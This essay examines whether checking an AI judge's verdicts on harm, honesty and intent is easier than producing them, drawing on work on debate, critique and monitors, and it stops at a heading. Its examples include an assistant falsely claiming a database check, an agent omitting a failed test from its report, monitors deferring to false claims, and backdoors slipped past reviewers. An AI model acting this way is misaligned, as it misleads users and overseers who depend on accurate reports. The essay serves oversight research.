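# The generator–verifier gap for judgements of harm, honesty and intent in AI systems

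## What it means to check a verdict on an AI system's behaviour

The generator–verifier gap is the difference in difficulty between producing an answer and checking it. A sudoku may take an hour to fill in and a minute to check. In mathematics and programming the gap is often wide, and AI developers have made heavy use of it in training. A model proposes many solutions, a computer tests them, and training reinforces the ones that pass. AI safety researchers want to know whether checking is also easier when the answer is a judgement about an AI system, for instance that its output is harmful, that it lied, or that it acted in order to deceive. In this section, a verdict is a judgement of this kind, with or without reasons, and the checker is the person or model that decides whether the verdict is right.

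AI systems produce far more text than people can read, so developers leave much of the judging to LLM judges, which are large language models that grade or classify other models' outputs. The strongest judges cost too much to run on everything, so developers also train monitors, which are small, cheap models that flag problems in another model's outputs. Monitors are often trained on a strong model's verdicts and tend to inherit the errors in them. Checking the verdicts before training would be valuable if it removed those errors, but if it added new ones, they could do damage for a long time before anyone noticed.

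### Behaving, judging and checking

Discussions of the gap often fail to distinguish between behaving well, judging behaviour and checking a judgement. An assistant behaves well when, for example, it refuses to help a stalker find an address. A model judges behaviour when it reads the transcript of a conversation and decides whether the assistant's reply was harmful. It checks a judgement when it is also given somebody's verdict, such as "harmful, because the second paragraph explains how to trace a number plate", and decides whether that verdict should stand.

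In their survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) distinguish a judge, which sees a prompt and an answer, from a "meta-judge", which also sees the judge's evaluation and checks it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) distinguished four tasks when they trained models at OpenAI to find flaws in summaries. The models learned to write a summary, say whether a summary had flaws, describe a flaw, and say whether someone's description of a flaw was valid. The last is a checking task, and the project assumed that it is easier than judging the summary unaided, much as confirming a bug in a program is easier than finding it.

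The familiar claim that people recognise good behaviour more easily than they produce it is about judging versus behaving. The gap for verdicts is between checking a judgement and making one, and evidence about either comparison only weakly supports conclusions about the other. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, for example, compared how well various models' own answers fit human preferences with how well the same models judge answers, and found a strong correlation. So a well-behaved model will probably be a decent judge, but the correlation doesn't show whether it would catch the mistakes in a verdict from an equally good judge.

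### One exchange, three verdicts

Suppose a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a pharmacy's AI assistant whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The assistant says yes, and says it checked the combination in the pharmacy's interaction database and found no problem. The session log contains no database lookup. An LLM judge reads the conversation and the log and returns three verdicts: the reply was harmful, it was dishonest, and the assistant intended to deceive.

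To check the verdict of harm, a checker can look in a drug reference and find within a minute that the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding. The checker then has to judge things that no reference covers, such as how likely the man was to act on the advice and how much added risk makes a reply harmful.

To check the verdict of dishonesty, the checker reads the log, which shows that the sentence about the database is false. Since a false statement isn't always a lie, the checker also looks for some sign that the assistant had the truth available, for instance that the record of its own actions was in its context when it wrote the sentence.

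The log is not enough to establish intent. The assistant may have written the sentence to stop the man worrying, or it may equally have done so because pharmacists in its training data often say such things. A checker could read any reasoning the assistant produced before it replied, or could test whether the claim disappears when the session is rerun with a warning that a pharmacist will inspect the log. Either observation would make one explanation more likely, but it is hard to name one that would settle the question.

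*The Future of Facts* (2026) sorts generator–verifier gaps into computational, factual and aesthetic ones. In aesthetic gaps, nobody can measure the quality of an output objectively. The pharmacy verdicts fall into more than one of these categories. Whether the log contains a lookup is a matter of fact, but deciding how much risk is too much is somewhat like an aesthetic judgement.

Verdicts on real medical cases suggest that the threshold matters a lot. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of decisions by clinical AI systems, an AI judge agreed fairly well with a reference standard from clinicians on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable (Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). It agreed much less on whether a decision was potentially unsafe (kappa of 0.21). The judge rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under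 the clinicians' standard, so if the standard is right, more than half of the judge's unsafe ratings were wrong. But the annotators also agreed with one another least about harm, so some of the disagreement may come from the standard itself.

### Why checking is easy in mathematics and code

A mathematical answer often comes with a certificate, which is computer scientists' term for a short piece of evidence that lets a checker confirm the answer without redoing the work. Cook, in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of a number made by multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but anyone who has them can prove it with a single multiplication. Similarly, a checker can test a proposed solution to a differential equation by substituting it into the equation, regardless of how the solution was found. In programming, a test suite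 serves the same purpose once someone has written it. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that reading code for mistakes is tedious, while running it against test cases with good coverage is quick.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every true "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows whether a computer can also solve all of these problems quickly, which is the P versus NP question. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP≠VNP, an algebraic analogue of P≠NP, in November 2026, but that P≠NP is still a conjecture.

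The definition guarantees a certificate only for "yes" answers, and verdicts have a similar limit. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, which Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. Anyone with the map data could add up its length. Researchers needed another fourteen months to show that no shorter trip existed, and the full computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on one machine. A verdict of "harmful" is like the trip, because the judge can point to the offending passage. A verdict of "nothing harmful anywhere in this agent's logs" is more like the claim that no shorter trip exists, because confirming it means going through the logs again.

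Proof checkers are the clearest example of checking. The best known, Lean, checks every logical step of a proof written in its formal language. Anthropic's proof of VP≠VNP passed three independently written checking programs, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. This kind of checking does not require understanding. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, was also fully formulated in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Mathematicians in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page manuscript was correct but said they had so far learned very little from it.

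Even when Lean checks a proof, somebody has to state the theorem correctly. If a person or model mistranslates it into Lean, the program may verify a different theorem from the one intended, a risk that Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) treats as more serious than bugs in Lean. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) makes the general point that verification is easy only once a specification exists. For the pharmacy's assistant, the specification would be a rule about how much risk makes a reply harmful, and writing a good one may take most of the effort.

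In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) set three conditions for a verifier. It should accept only what is true, checking a candidate should take far less work than producing one, and a model in training should not be able to get false claims accepted. They argue that proof checkers, program execution and the rules of games meet all three conditions, and that human raters and LLM judges fail the third once a model is trained hard enough to please them. In the pharmacy case, searching the log for a database call would meet these conditions. Nearly everything else the checker does there depends on somebody's reading of the evidence.

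Search gives a further reason to doubt that the mathematical gap carries over. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) observes that any verifier can serve as a generator: propose candidates one after another, test each, and stop at the first that passes. The gap is therefore the work of searching. A 2,000-digit number has an astronomical number of candidate factors, but a bare verdict of "harmful" or "not harmful" has only two candidates, so a checker able to tell reliably whether the verdict is right could have produced it with about the same effort, and there is no gap to exploit. Any advantage in checking must come from the reasons given for the verdict. If the judge has searched a long transcript and found the telling passage, the checker need only read that passage and decide whether it supports the verdict.

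Critique and debate are both meant to give a checker reasons of this kind. A critique is a written statement of what is wrong with an answer or a verdict. In a debate, a judge decides after two models argue opposite sides or one attacks the other's answer. Neither procedure produces a certificate in the mathematical sense, because a persuasive objection can still be wrong.

### Cheaper, or more accurate

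"Easier to check" can mean that checking takes less time or computation than producing the answer, or that the checker is right more often than the producer. The two don't necessarily go together, although both are true of checking a factorisation by multiplying two primes.

Checking a verdict can take more work than stating it. Wei lists tasks where checking an answer takes about as much work as producing it, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, and tasks where checking takes more, such as essay writing, since an essay may take longer to fact-check than to write. A judge can assert in one sentence that an assistant has been nudging customers towards expensive products for a month, but a checker may need to read the month's conversations.

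*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* tested models on multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems, and found that the models were often less accurate at checking solutions than at solving the same problems. They accepted right solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and they missed small errors in solutions that were nearly right, though explicit criteria helped them check better.

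The experiment closest to a comparison of checking with judging is in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025). In it, 32 graduates worked through five sets of exam questions in three stages. Some participants answered a question. Others saw two answers, then wrote a critique and a final answer of their own. Others saw the answers and two critiques, and criticised the critiques. On the mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 66% to 83% to 91% across the stages, while time per question stayed at about 15 minutes.

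Part of that gain arises because participants at the last stage can draw on four earlier pieces of work. Wen and colleagues allowed for this by comparing each final stage with a majority vote that used the same total effort. In mathematics the best such vote reached 87%, four points below the final stage. On the other four exams it came within two points of the final stage. Exam questions also have answer keys, and participants could in principle work out the answers themselves, which someone checking the verdict on the pharmacy assistant's intent cannot do.

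Language models did less well in the same study. Qwen2.5 14B, a small model of the time, mostly followed the consensus of the two answers it saw. It settled on the right answer in 98.4% of cases when both were right, 55.5% when only one was right, and 1.1% when both were wrong.

Models have improved enormously since then, but they still tend to defer to a verdict they are shown. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four models the tools to inspect an AI agent's work and asked whether the agent had completed its task. They then repeated the test with an added sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. This claim was false in the cases counted here, and it overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct. In 67–75% of these reversals by the two Claude models, the model investigated, stated the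 right conclusion, and then deferred to the expert. Four of the five sets of tasks involved databases, files, code and terminal commands, where the evidence is about as firm as evidence can be, and the fifth involved checking claims on the open web. A model checking a verdict on intent has much weaker evidence, so I expect it to defer at least as often.

### When checking beats accepting the verdict

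Whether a checker improves a set of verdicts depends on two rates that pull against each other. The correction rate, *c*, is the share of wrong verdicts that the checker overturns. The false-overturn rate, *f*, is the share of right verdicts that it overturns. If a share *p* of yes-or-no verdicts is right at the start, then

accuracy after checking = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

The first term counts right verdicts that the checker keeps, and the second counts wrong verdicts that it corrects. Overturning a wrong verdict always gives the right one when only two verdicts are possible, but it may not when there are more. Checking is better than accepting every verdict when the wrong verdicts it corrects, (1 − *p*)*c*, outnumber the right verdicts it overturns, *pf*, which means *f* must be below *c*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

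If 850 of 1,000 verdicts are right and a checker overturns 60% of the wrong ones, it corrects 90 of the 150 errors. The total number of correct verdicts then depends on how many of the 850 right ones it also overturns.

| Right before checking | Correction rate | False-overturn rate | Errors repaired | Right verdicts lost | Accuracy after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 850 | 60% | 4% | 90 | 34 | 90.6% |
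| 850 | 60% | 10.6% | 90 | 90 | 85.0% (break-even) |
| 850 | 60% | 12% | 90 | 102 | 83.8% |
| 980 | 60% | 1.2% | 12 | 12 | 98.0% (break-even) |
| 980 | 60% | 4% | 12 | 39 | 95.3% |

The same checker, with a false-overturn rate of 4%, raises the weaker judge's accuracy by almost six points but lowers the stronger judge's by almost three. The stronger judge's accuracy falls because it makes few errors for the checker to correct, while its many correct verdicts give the checker more chances to overturn one wrongly.

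Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived the same formula for models that review their own answers, and their measurements show the effect on school mathematics problems. Llama 3 8B wrongly abandoned 8.3% of its right answers on review and still improved from 71.0% to 78.1%, because it had many errors to fix and fixed 44.9% of them. GPT-4 Turbo abandoned only 3.2% of its right answers and fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. Its break-even rate was about 1.6%. Both are old models, but the arithmetic does not depend on the model. (Elsewhere the two rates have other names. *S²R* (2025) calls them the incorrect-to-correct and correct-to-incorrect rates.)

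Telling the checker to be stricter can lower accuracy. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Yang and colleagues compared a prompt that asked Llama 3 8B the question again with one that urged it to find errors. The stricter prompt raised the correction rate from 29.8% to 62.3%, but it also raised the false-overturn rate from 14.0% to 45.4%. With the model's starting accuracy of 62.3%, the formula gives a final accuracy of about 57.5% for the stricter prompt. A study that reported only how many errors the checker caught would make this prompt look like a large improvement.

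Repetition also has limited benefit. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies the formula repeatedly and shows that accuracy settles at *c*/(*c* + *f*), whatever the starting accuracy. For the checker in the table, that is 93.8% when *f* is 4% and 83.3% when *f* is 12%. This assumes that both rates stay constant across rounds, which is probably optimistic, since a checker that missed an error once is likely to miss it again.

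The correction rate is also likely to fall as judges get better. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that the errors of strong generators are harder to detect than those of weak ones. If the same holds for verdicts, a checker might catch 30% rather than 60% of the errors made by a judge that is right 98% of the time, and the break-even false-overturn rate would drop from 1.2% to 0.6%. To test whether a checker meets that standard, an experimenter needs reference labels with an error rate well under 0.6%. An answer key can supply them for school mathematics, but the clinicians' disagreements suggest that labels this accurate will be hard to get for harm.

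## The view that checking is easier for alignment, as it is elsewhere

Some researchers who developed today's methods of training AI models think that the generator–verifier gap extends well beyond mathematics and code. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, made a well-known case for this view in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). OpenAI planned to have AI systems do alignment research while people evaluated the results. The plan saves effort only if evaluating research is easier than doing it, and Leike called this gap "a very general principle that holds across many domains".

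### Leike's examples from other fields

Leike begins with formal problems, where the gap follows if P≠NP, as most computer scientists believe. His other examples have no formal definition of success. Spectators can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones without knowing how to build one. Employers spend far less time assessing work than their staff spend doing it, and Leike argues that a firm whose assessments were no better than chance would lose out to its competitors. He allows that nutritional supplements are an exception, because buyers can't test them without laboratory equipment and many products don't contain what the label claims.

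Leike's example from academic research is the closest to alignment. By his estimate, a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, and its reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. Yet reviewing committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject when the conference compared them. Leike considers this very high, given that people who rated model outputs for OpenAI agreed only 70–80% of the time.

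The raw 77% agreement overstates how much the reviewers had in common. If each committee accepts a quarter of papers, two committees deciding at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so kappa is about 0.39. That falls between the clinical AI judge's agreement with clinicians about diagnoses and its agreement with them about unsafe decisions. The committees may also have agreed on some papers because the same superficial strengths impressed both. Still, Leike's principle is only that checking is easier than producing, which can be true even when checking is hard. Reviewers clearly learn something about 1,000 hours of work from 12 hours of reading.

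### The extension to alignment research

Leike thinks these examples are "gesturing very heavily towards" the claim that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce, but don't prove it. He developed the argument in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023). Suppose a language model writes a program too large for a person to review, and a second model points to a line and gives an input that makes the program fail. The person can confirm this bug much more easily than they could have found it. This example is closer to the gap for verdicts than the ones about sport or smartphones, because the person is checking a model's judgement.

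Leike imagines repeating this step. People evaluate some tasks unaided and use them to train an assistant. With the assistant's help, they can evaluate harder tasks, train a better assistant on those, and so on. After one step, people could evaluate any alignment proposal whose flaws they would recognise once an assistant had pointed them out. Leike concedes that nobody knows how to tell which tasks people can evaluate at each step. A model might be better at telling this than its supervisors, and might misbehave on the tasks they can't evaluate.

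Leike also granted, in response to audience questions, that cryptography has counterexamples. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. A listener replied that digital signatures work the other way round, because forging one without the secret key is very hard but anyone can verify it. Leike answered that exceptions matter only if they include the tasks of interest, and he claimed that alignment research is not one of them. But in both cryptographic cases, which task is easy depends on who holds the secret. A deceptive model is like someone encrypting a message, since it has information about its own output that the checker lacks.

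Leike had also warned in the 2022 essay that a malicious AI system could plant a backdoor in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and that a reviewer who didn't know the trick would approve the code. He added that if it is unsafe to run a program before reviewing it, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

He also pointed out that if alignment proposals are no easier to evaluate than to devise, people are in trouble even without AI researchers. Someone who found a good proposal couldn't convince anyone else of it, so people would have to wait until everyone had thought of it independently. The same reply applies to verdicts. If nobody could check a judgement that an assistant had lied, a reviewer who spotted the lie couldn't convince a colleague. But reviewers can do this by pointing to a line in the log. However, the reply only shows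 that people can evaluate honest work. A colleague's proposal may contain mistakes, but probably nobody has optimised it to get past reviewers, whereas training may have optimised a model's proposal to do that.

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Leike applied the principle directly to verdicts. He described the problem as answering yes-or-no questions without access to the correct labels, such as whether a statement is true or whether an agent harmed someone during a long series of actions. He argued that if misconduct is easier to detect than to carry out, a monitor that makes full use of its abilities will catch an agent of similar size. He called this a bold claim and invited the audience to disagree. He assumed that the gap exists for misconduct and gave no separate evidence for it.

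### Leike's view in 2026

Leike has since become more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved*, written after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, he reports that newer models behave much better in automated audits. In these audits, one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving, and an LLM judge evaluates the transcript. Part of his optimism therefore depends on the judge's verdicts being roughly right. Leike calls this measure very imperfect but the best available.

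He also reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", although his team spent much of 2025 on them. The team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has labels don't benefit from reasoning. If verdicts on harm don't benefit from it either, giving a checker more arguments to think about may not help much.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which Leike co-authored, provides the best recent evidence for the generator–verifier gap in alignment research. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The study measured how much they closed the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. Two human researchers had closed 23% of that performance gap in seven days, and the Claude agents closed 97% in five. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they spend far less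 time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them.

That is an impression, not a measurement, and the researchers were helped a great deal by a server that scored every idea against hidden correct labels. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which announced the study, explains that the team chose the problem because it had a single objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems are less neat. A follow-up from Anthropic is more relevant to verdicts because its agents try to reduce failures such as deception, but it uses existing benchmarks as proxies for success.

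### Christiano's version

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training models on human ratings and now heads the Alignment Research Center, defends a similar view from his experience of research. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubts that people could verify an AI system's contributions to alignment. Christiano observes that a mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with it, and that it is much easier to confirm that quantum mechanics explains the data than to invent it. He expects the same of philosophy and alignment, particularly when ideas come with convincing justifications. However, the checkers he describes often have more to go on than the finished product. For software, he assumes that they can run the program, read clear explanations and see good tests.

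On this view, a checker only needs to recognise good work, and can reject bad work for one serious flaw. Christiano's example is computer hardware for AI. Someone who tries to build chips that people will think are useful will usually end up building useful chips. A fraudster might deliberately build chips that only look useful, but would have to prepare for every objection. Christiano thinks that recognising a good argument that the chips are useless is much easier than designing them.

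This advantage is smaller for verdicts. When a checker rejects a good research proposal, the generator has to try again, but when it rejects a verdict of "harmful", it effectively declares the output harmless. A judge may also reach the right verdict for a bad reason, such as citing the wrong passage of a transcript. A checker that overturned every verdict with flawed reasoning would correct many errors, but it would also overturn many correct verdicts.

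Christiano accepts that when evaluation is brief, fooling the evaluator is easier than doing good work. He thinks the balance shifts quickly towards good work as evaluators get more time and well-informed critics to point out flaws. This kind of attention is possible for research proposals but not for the millions of transcripts that a cheap monitor reads.

He also does not treat the gap as a reason for confidence about alignment overall. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that better graders would help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argued that penalising models for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

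### What a limited judge can settle with two debaters

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) make the theoretical case for assisted checking in *AI safety via debate*. Their central claim is that when two AI systems debate before a human judge, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

In their example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow this one line of argument instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the weather. A debater who abandons the line loses, and the debate ends when one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind.

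To show how much debate could achieve, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, *H*, that runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, *q*. The debaters have unlimited computing power. *H* can settle a wider range of questions when it receives more statements from them.

| What the judge sees | When the answer is "yes" | Problems the judge can settle |
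|---|---|---|
| The question alone | *H*(*q*) = 1 | P |
| One piece of evidence, *x* | For some *x*, *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1 | NP |
| Evidence *x* and a reply *y* | For some *x*, every *y* gives *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 | Σ₂P, one level above NP |
| A long debate, with polynomially many turns | For some first statement, whatever the reply, there is a further statement, and so on, such that *H* = 1 | PSPACE |

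PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains every problem in NP and probably many harder ones, such as deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

The judge can settle such problems because it has to read only one path through the tree of possible arguments. If the speaker at each turn can choose among ten statements, a 20-turn debate can go 10²⁰ ways, but the judge reads only 20 statements. These can be enough because each debater chooses statements by anticipating the replies. The last speaker will make a winning statement if there is one. The speaker before can predict this and choose accordingly, and the same reasoning works back to the opening. With optimal play, Alice wins exactly when she has an opening that survives every possible reply.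 The judge can ignore the other branches because Bob would have taken one of them if it had led to a win for him.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, a range of about 10³⁰ numbers. She must also give the count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If the total is false, at least one of these counts is false too, and Bob points to it. Alice then divides that half in two, and after 100 rounds they are arguing about a single number. By then the judge has checked 100 additions and only has to test whether that number is prime. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob never has a false count to point to.

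Debate could help most with the verdict that nothing in an agent's logs is harmful, which has no short proof. An opponent who disagrees has to point to a passage, and the judge only has to read that passage. If a strong opponent finds nothing convincing, the logs are probably clean. Because human time is limited, Irving and colleagues also suggest training models to predict the judge's decisions. They expect these models could be weaker than the debaters, in which case small monitors could do the job.

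Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only". The theorem requires optimal play, and a judge may be misled if Bob overlooks the flaw in Alice's case or, as later work on debate found, if nobody can locate the flaw. The theorem also lets the designer choose a judge to suit the problem, whereas the judge of harm is a particular person or model. Even perfect debaters can only establish what that judge would conclude after hearing the best arguments, so whether the conclusion is correct depends on the judge.

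### The argument applied to verdicts

Put together, these arguments support the following case for a gap in judgements about AI systems.

1. In mathematics, code and games, which have clear tests of success, checking an answer is usually easier than producing it.
2. In research, hiring and shopping, which often lack such tests, people can still usually recognise good work more easily than they can produce it.
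3. Producing a well-supported verdict on an AI system takes work, because the judge must search the evidence and decide which parts matter.
4. Once a checker has seen the reasons for a verdict of harm, dishonesty or intent, and the best objections to them, it can reliably tell whether the verdict is right without repeating that work. *(This premise carries the extension from tasks with a clear test.)*
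5. Critique and debate can supply the reasons and objections, because lying is harder than refuting a lie.
6. Therefore, a checker can reliably tell whether a verdict on harm, honesty or intent is right with less work than it took to produce.

Premise 4 needs separate evidence, because being able to recognise good papers or phones doesn't show that a checker can see what makes a verdict right. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. In the pharmacy case, premise 4 is plausible for most of the verdict of dishonesty, which a checker can settle from the session log, but less plausible for the threshold of harm and for intent.

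*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) disputes that checking is easier for one high-stakes verdict, how likely it is that the next generation of AI agents is free of hidden aims. That verdict involves tasks that have no clear criteria and on which, according to the paper, human judgement is systematically flawed. A checker who shares those flaws could read every argument on both sides and still approve the wrong verdict.

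## The view that checking fails on the properties that matter most

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, rejects the general principle behind Leike's and Christiano's arguments. He thinks it rests on a biased sample, because people mostly delegate work they can easily judge and so think of that work when they ask whether checking is easy. He also thinks the sample leaves out some crucial properties of AI systems, such as whether a system is strategically deceiving its developers.

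### A sample of easy checks

Many people with a technical background are confident in checking because they believe that P≠NP. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains this informally as the claim that computers can't efficiently find everything they can efficiently verify.

But by definition, NP contains only problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check, so the P ≠ NP conjecture has no bearing on other problems. Wentworth thinks a more accurate, though much less impressive, slogan would be that verification is easier than generation among problems where verification is easy.

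He suspects that everyday examples involve a similar selection. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, but only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. If missing one carried the death penalty, he argues, almost nobody would feel competent to review. A commenter replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under such a rule either. Even mathematicians accepted Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem for eleven years before someone found the error.

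### Programs that halt

Wentworth gives the halting problem as a counterexample to the idea that checking is easier than generating. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that only prints "hello", but no method can decide for every program whether it will stop or run forever.

A checker could just run the program and wait. If the program stops, the checker has its answer, but if it is still running after a year, it might stop tomorrow or never. Alan Turing proved that no cleverer method works for every program. Suppose somebody had written a perfect checker, *H*, which reads any program and its input and correctly answers whether the program will halt. A programmer could use *H* to build another program, *D*, which works as follows:

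1. *D* reads the text of some program and asks *H* whether that program would halt if its input were its own text.
2. If *H* answers "yes", *D* loops forever.
3. If *H* answers "no", *D* stops.

When *D* runs on its own text, it loops forever if *H* outputs "halts" and stops if *H* outputs "doesn't halt". *H* is wrong either way, so a perfect checker can't exist.

Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of a program's behaviour, except those that all programs share or all lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which is easy to adapt to a harmful act. Suppose a program runs an arbitrary second program in isolation and, once that finishes, emails a patient's records to a stranger. It leaks the records exactly when the second program halts. A checker that could always predict leaks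 could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, conclude that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned.

These theorems don't strictly apply to a verdict on a single conversation, because they concern programs that may run forever, and a transcript has an end. They also rule out only a method that works for every program, and plenty of individual programs are easy to check. Wentworth's comparison is uneven because the writer can pick one convenient program while the checker has to handle any program. A commenter made the same point with a pile of sand that must be more than six inches tall. The maker can build it to twelve inches, but the checker may be handed a pile of 6.0000001 inches and would need very precise instruments and an exact definition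 of "tall" to judge it.

### Sending the program back

The main reply under Wentworth's post was that a checker doesn't have to decide every case. If the checker can't tell whether a program halts, the checker can reject it and ask the programmer for a plainer one. A programmer who wants to satisfy the checker will write something that obviously halts, or will explain why it does.

An explanation can make checking much easier, as the two primes do for someone checking a factorisation. Melo and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI. Nobody can check an arbitrary model, but developers can build models from operations they have already proved to be aligned, so that the design comes with a proof.

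Wentworth answered that this works badly against an adversary. A checker sends back only what it notices it can't follow, and a programmer who wants to fool it will look for a program that seems easy to follow but isn't. His critic replied that people can usually see such a trick once somebody points it out. The critic had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks quickly once they knew where to look.

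Wentworth didn't find this reassuring, because people would fail to notice the most successful tricks and might not believe someone who pointed them out. He cited the unreliability of juries as evidence that jurors can miss a flaw in one side's case even after the other side's lawyer exposes it. The critic suggested looking at areas where the truth eventually comes out. If Alice thinks a program has a security hole and nobody follows her reasoning, she can demonstrate it by breaking in. That is a good test for code, but it can't settle most disputes about intent, because nobody can demonstrate an AI system's motive in the same way.

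### Two verdicts without clear grounds

For verdicts, the reply suggests accepting a finding of harm or deception only if it gives grounds the checker can confirm. This would exclude many mistaken verdicts, but also correct ones that lack such grounds. The judge can rewrite its reasons, but it can't change what the AI system did to make it easier to judge.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of an AI system whose complex plan for cutting a business's costs subtly recommends excluding certain kinds of client. Suppose the business is a home-care agency. The plan moves all bookings online, closes the telephone line and stops offering visits shorter than half an hour. Each change has an ordinary commercial reason, but together they would exclude most clients with dementia, who book by telephone and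 need short visits. An LLM judge calls the plan harmful because it would exclude these clients.

The checker finds no sentence about dementia in the plan and asks for plainer grounds. If the judge has the agency's records, it can apply the new rules to them and report, say, that 46 of the 60 clients with dementia would lose their visits, compared with 30 of the 300 others. The checker can repeat this count, so the reply to Wentworth works well here. But a monitor often sees only the conversation. Without the records, the judge can only predict who books by telephone, so the checker rejects its correct verdict under the rule, and the agency adopts the plan as if it were harmless.

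The checker could reject any plan it can't confirm is safe. That would rule out this plan but also many harmless ones, since almost any cut in service affects some clients more than others.

The rule has a different effect on deception. Suppose an AI agent tests a program before release and truthfully reports that all 212 tests in the standard suite passed. It also ran a test under heavy traffic, which failed, but the report omits this. The judge concludes that the agent left out the failure to get the program released. The log confirms that the agent saw the failure, but doesn't show why the agent left it out. The agent may have thought the request covered only the standard suite.

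If asked for a plainer verdict, the judge can say that the report omits a failure the agent knew about. The checker can confirm this, but it is no longer a verdict about intent. All summaries leave things out, so a monitor trained on such verdicts would flag many honest summaries. The original verdict would probably have passed if the agent had written in its reasoning that the failure would delay the release. The rule therefore favours verdicts on agents that record their motives, which a more careful deceiver wouldn't do.

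Here is an invented example of how much this could matter. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports are deceptive, and the judge flags 90 of these along with 30 honest ones. The checker can confirm the grounds for 40 of the 90 correct flags and mistakenly confirms 2 of the 30 wrong ones.

| | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Deceptive reports missed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every flag | 90 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
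| Accept only flags with confirmed grounds | 40 | 2 | 60 | 62 |

The rule removes 28 wrong flags and 50 correct ones, so the share of flags that are correct rises from 75% to 95%, but the total number of errors also rises. The rule may still be worth using when false alarms do serious harm, for example if every flag shuts down a hospital's booking system.

A developer could also set the 78 rejected flags aside instead of treating those reports as honest. The other 922 labels would then contain just 12 errors, but half the deceptive reports would be missing from the data, and nearly every example labelled "deceptive" would have plain evidence of deception. A monitor trained on these labels might learn little about deception that is harder to spot.

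### Faults that buyers don't look for

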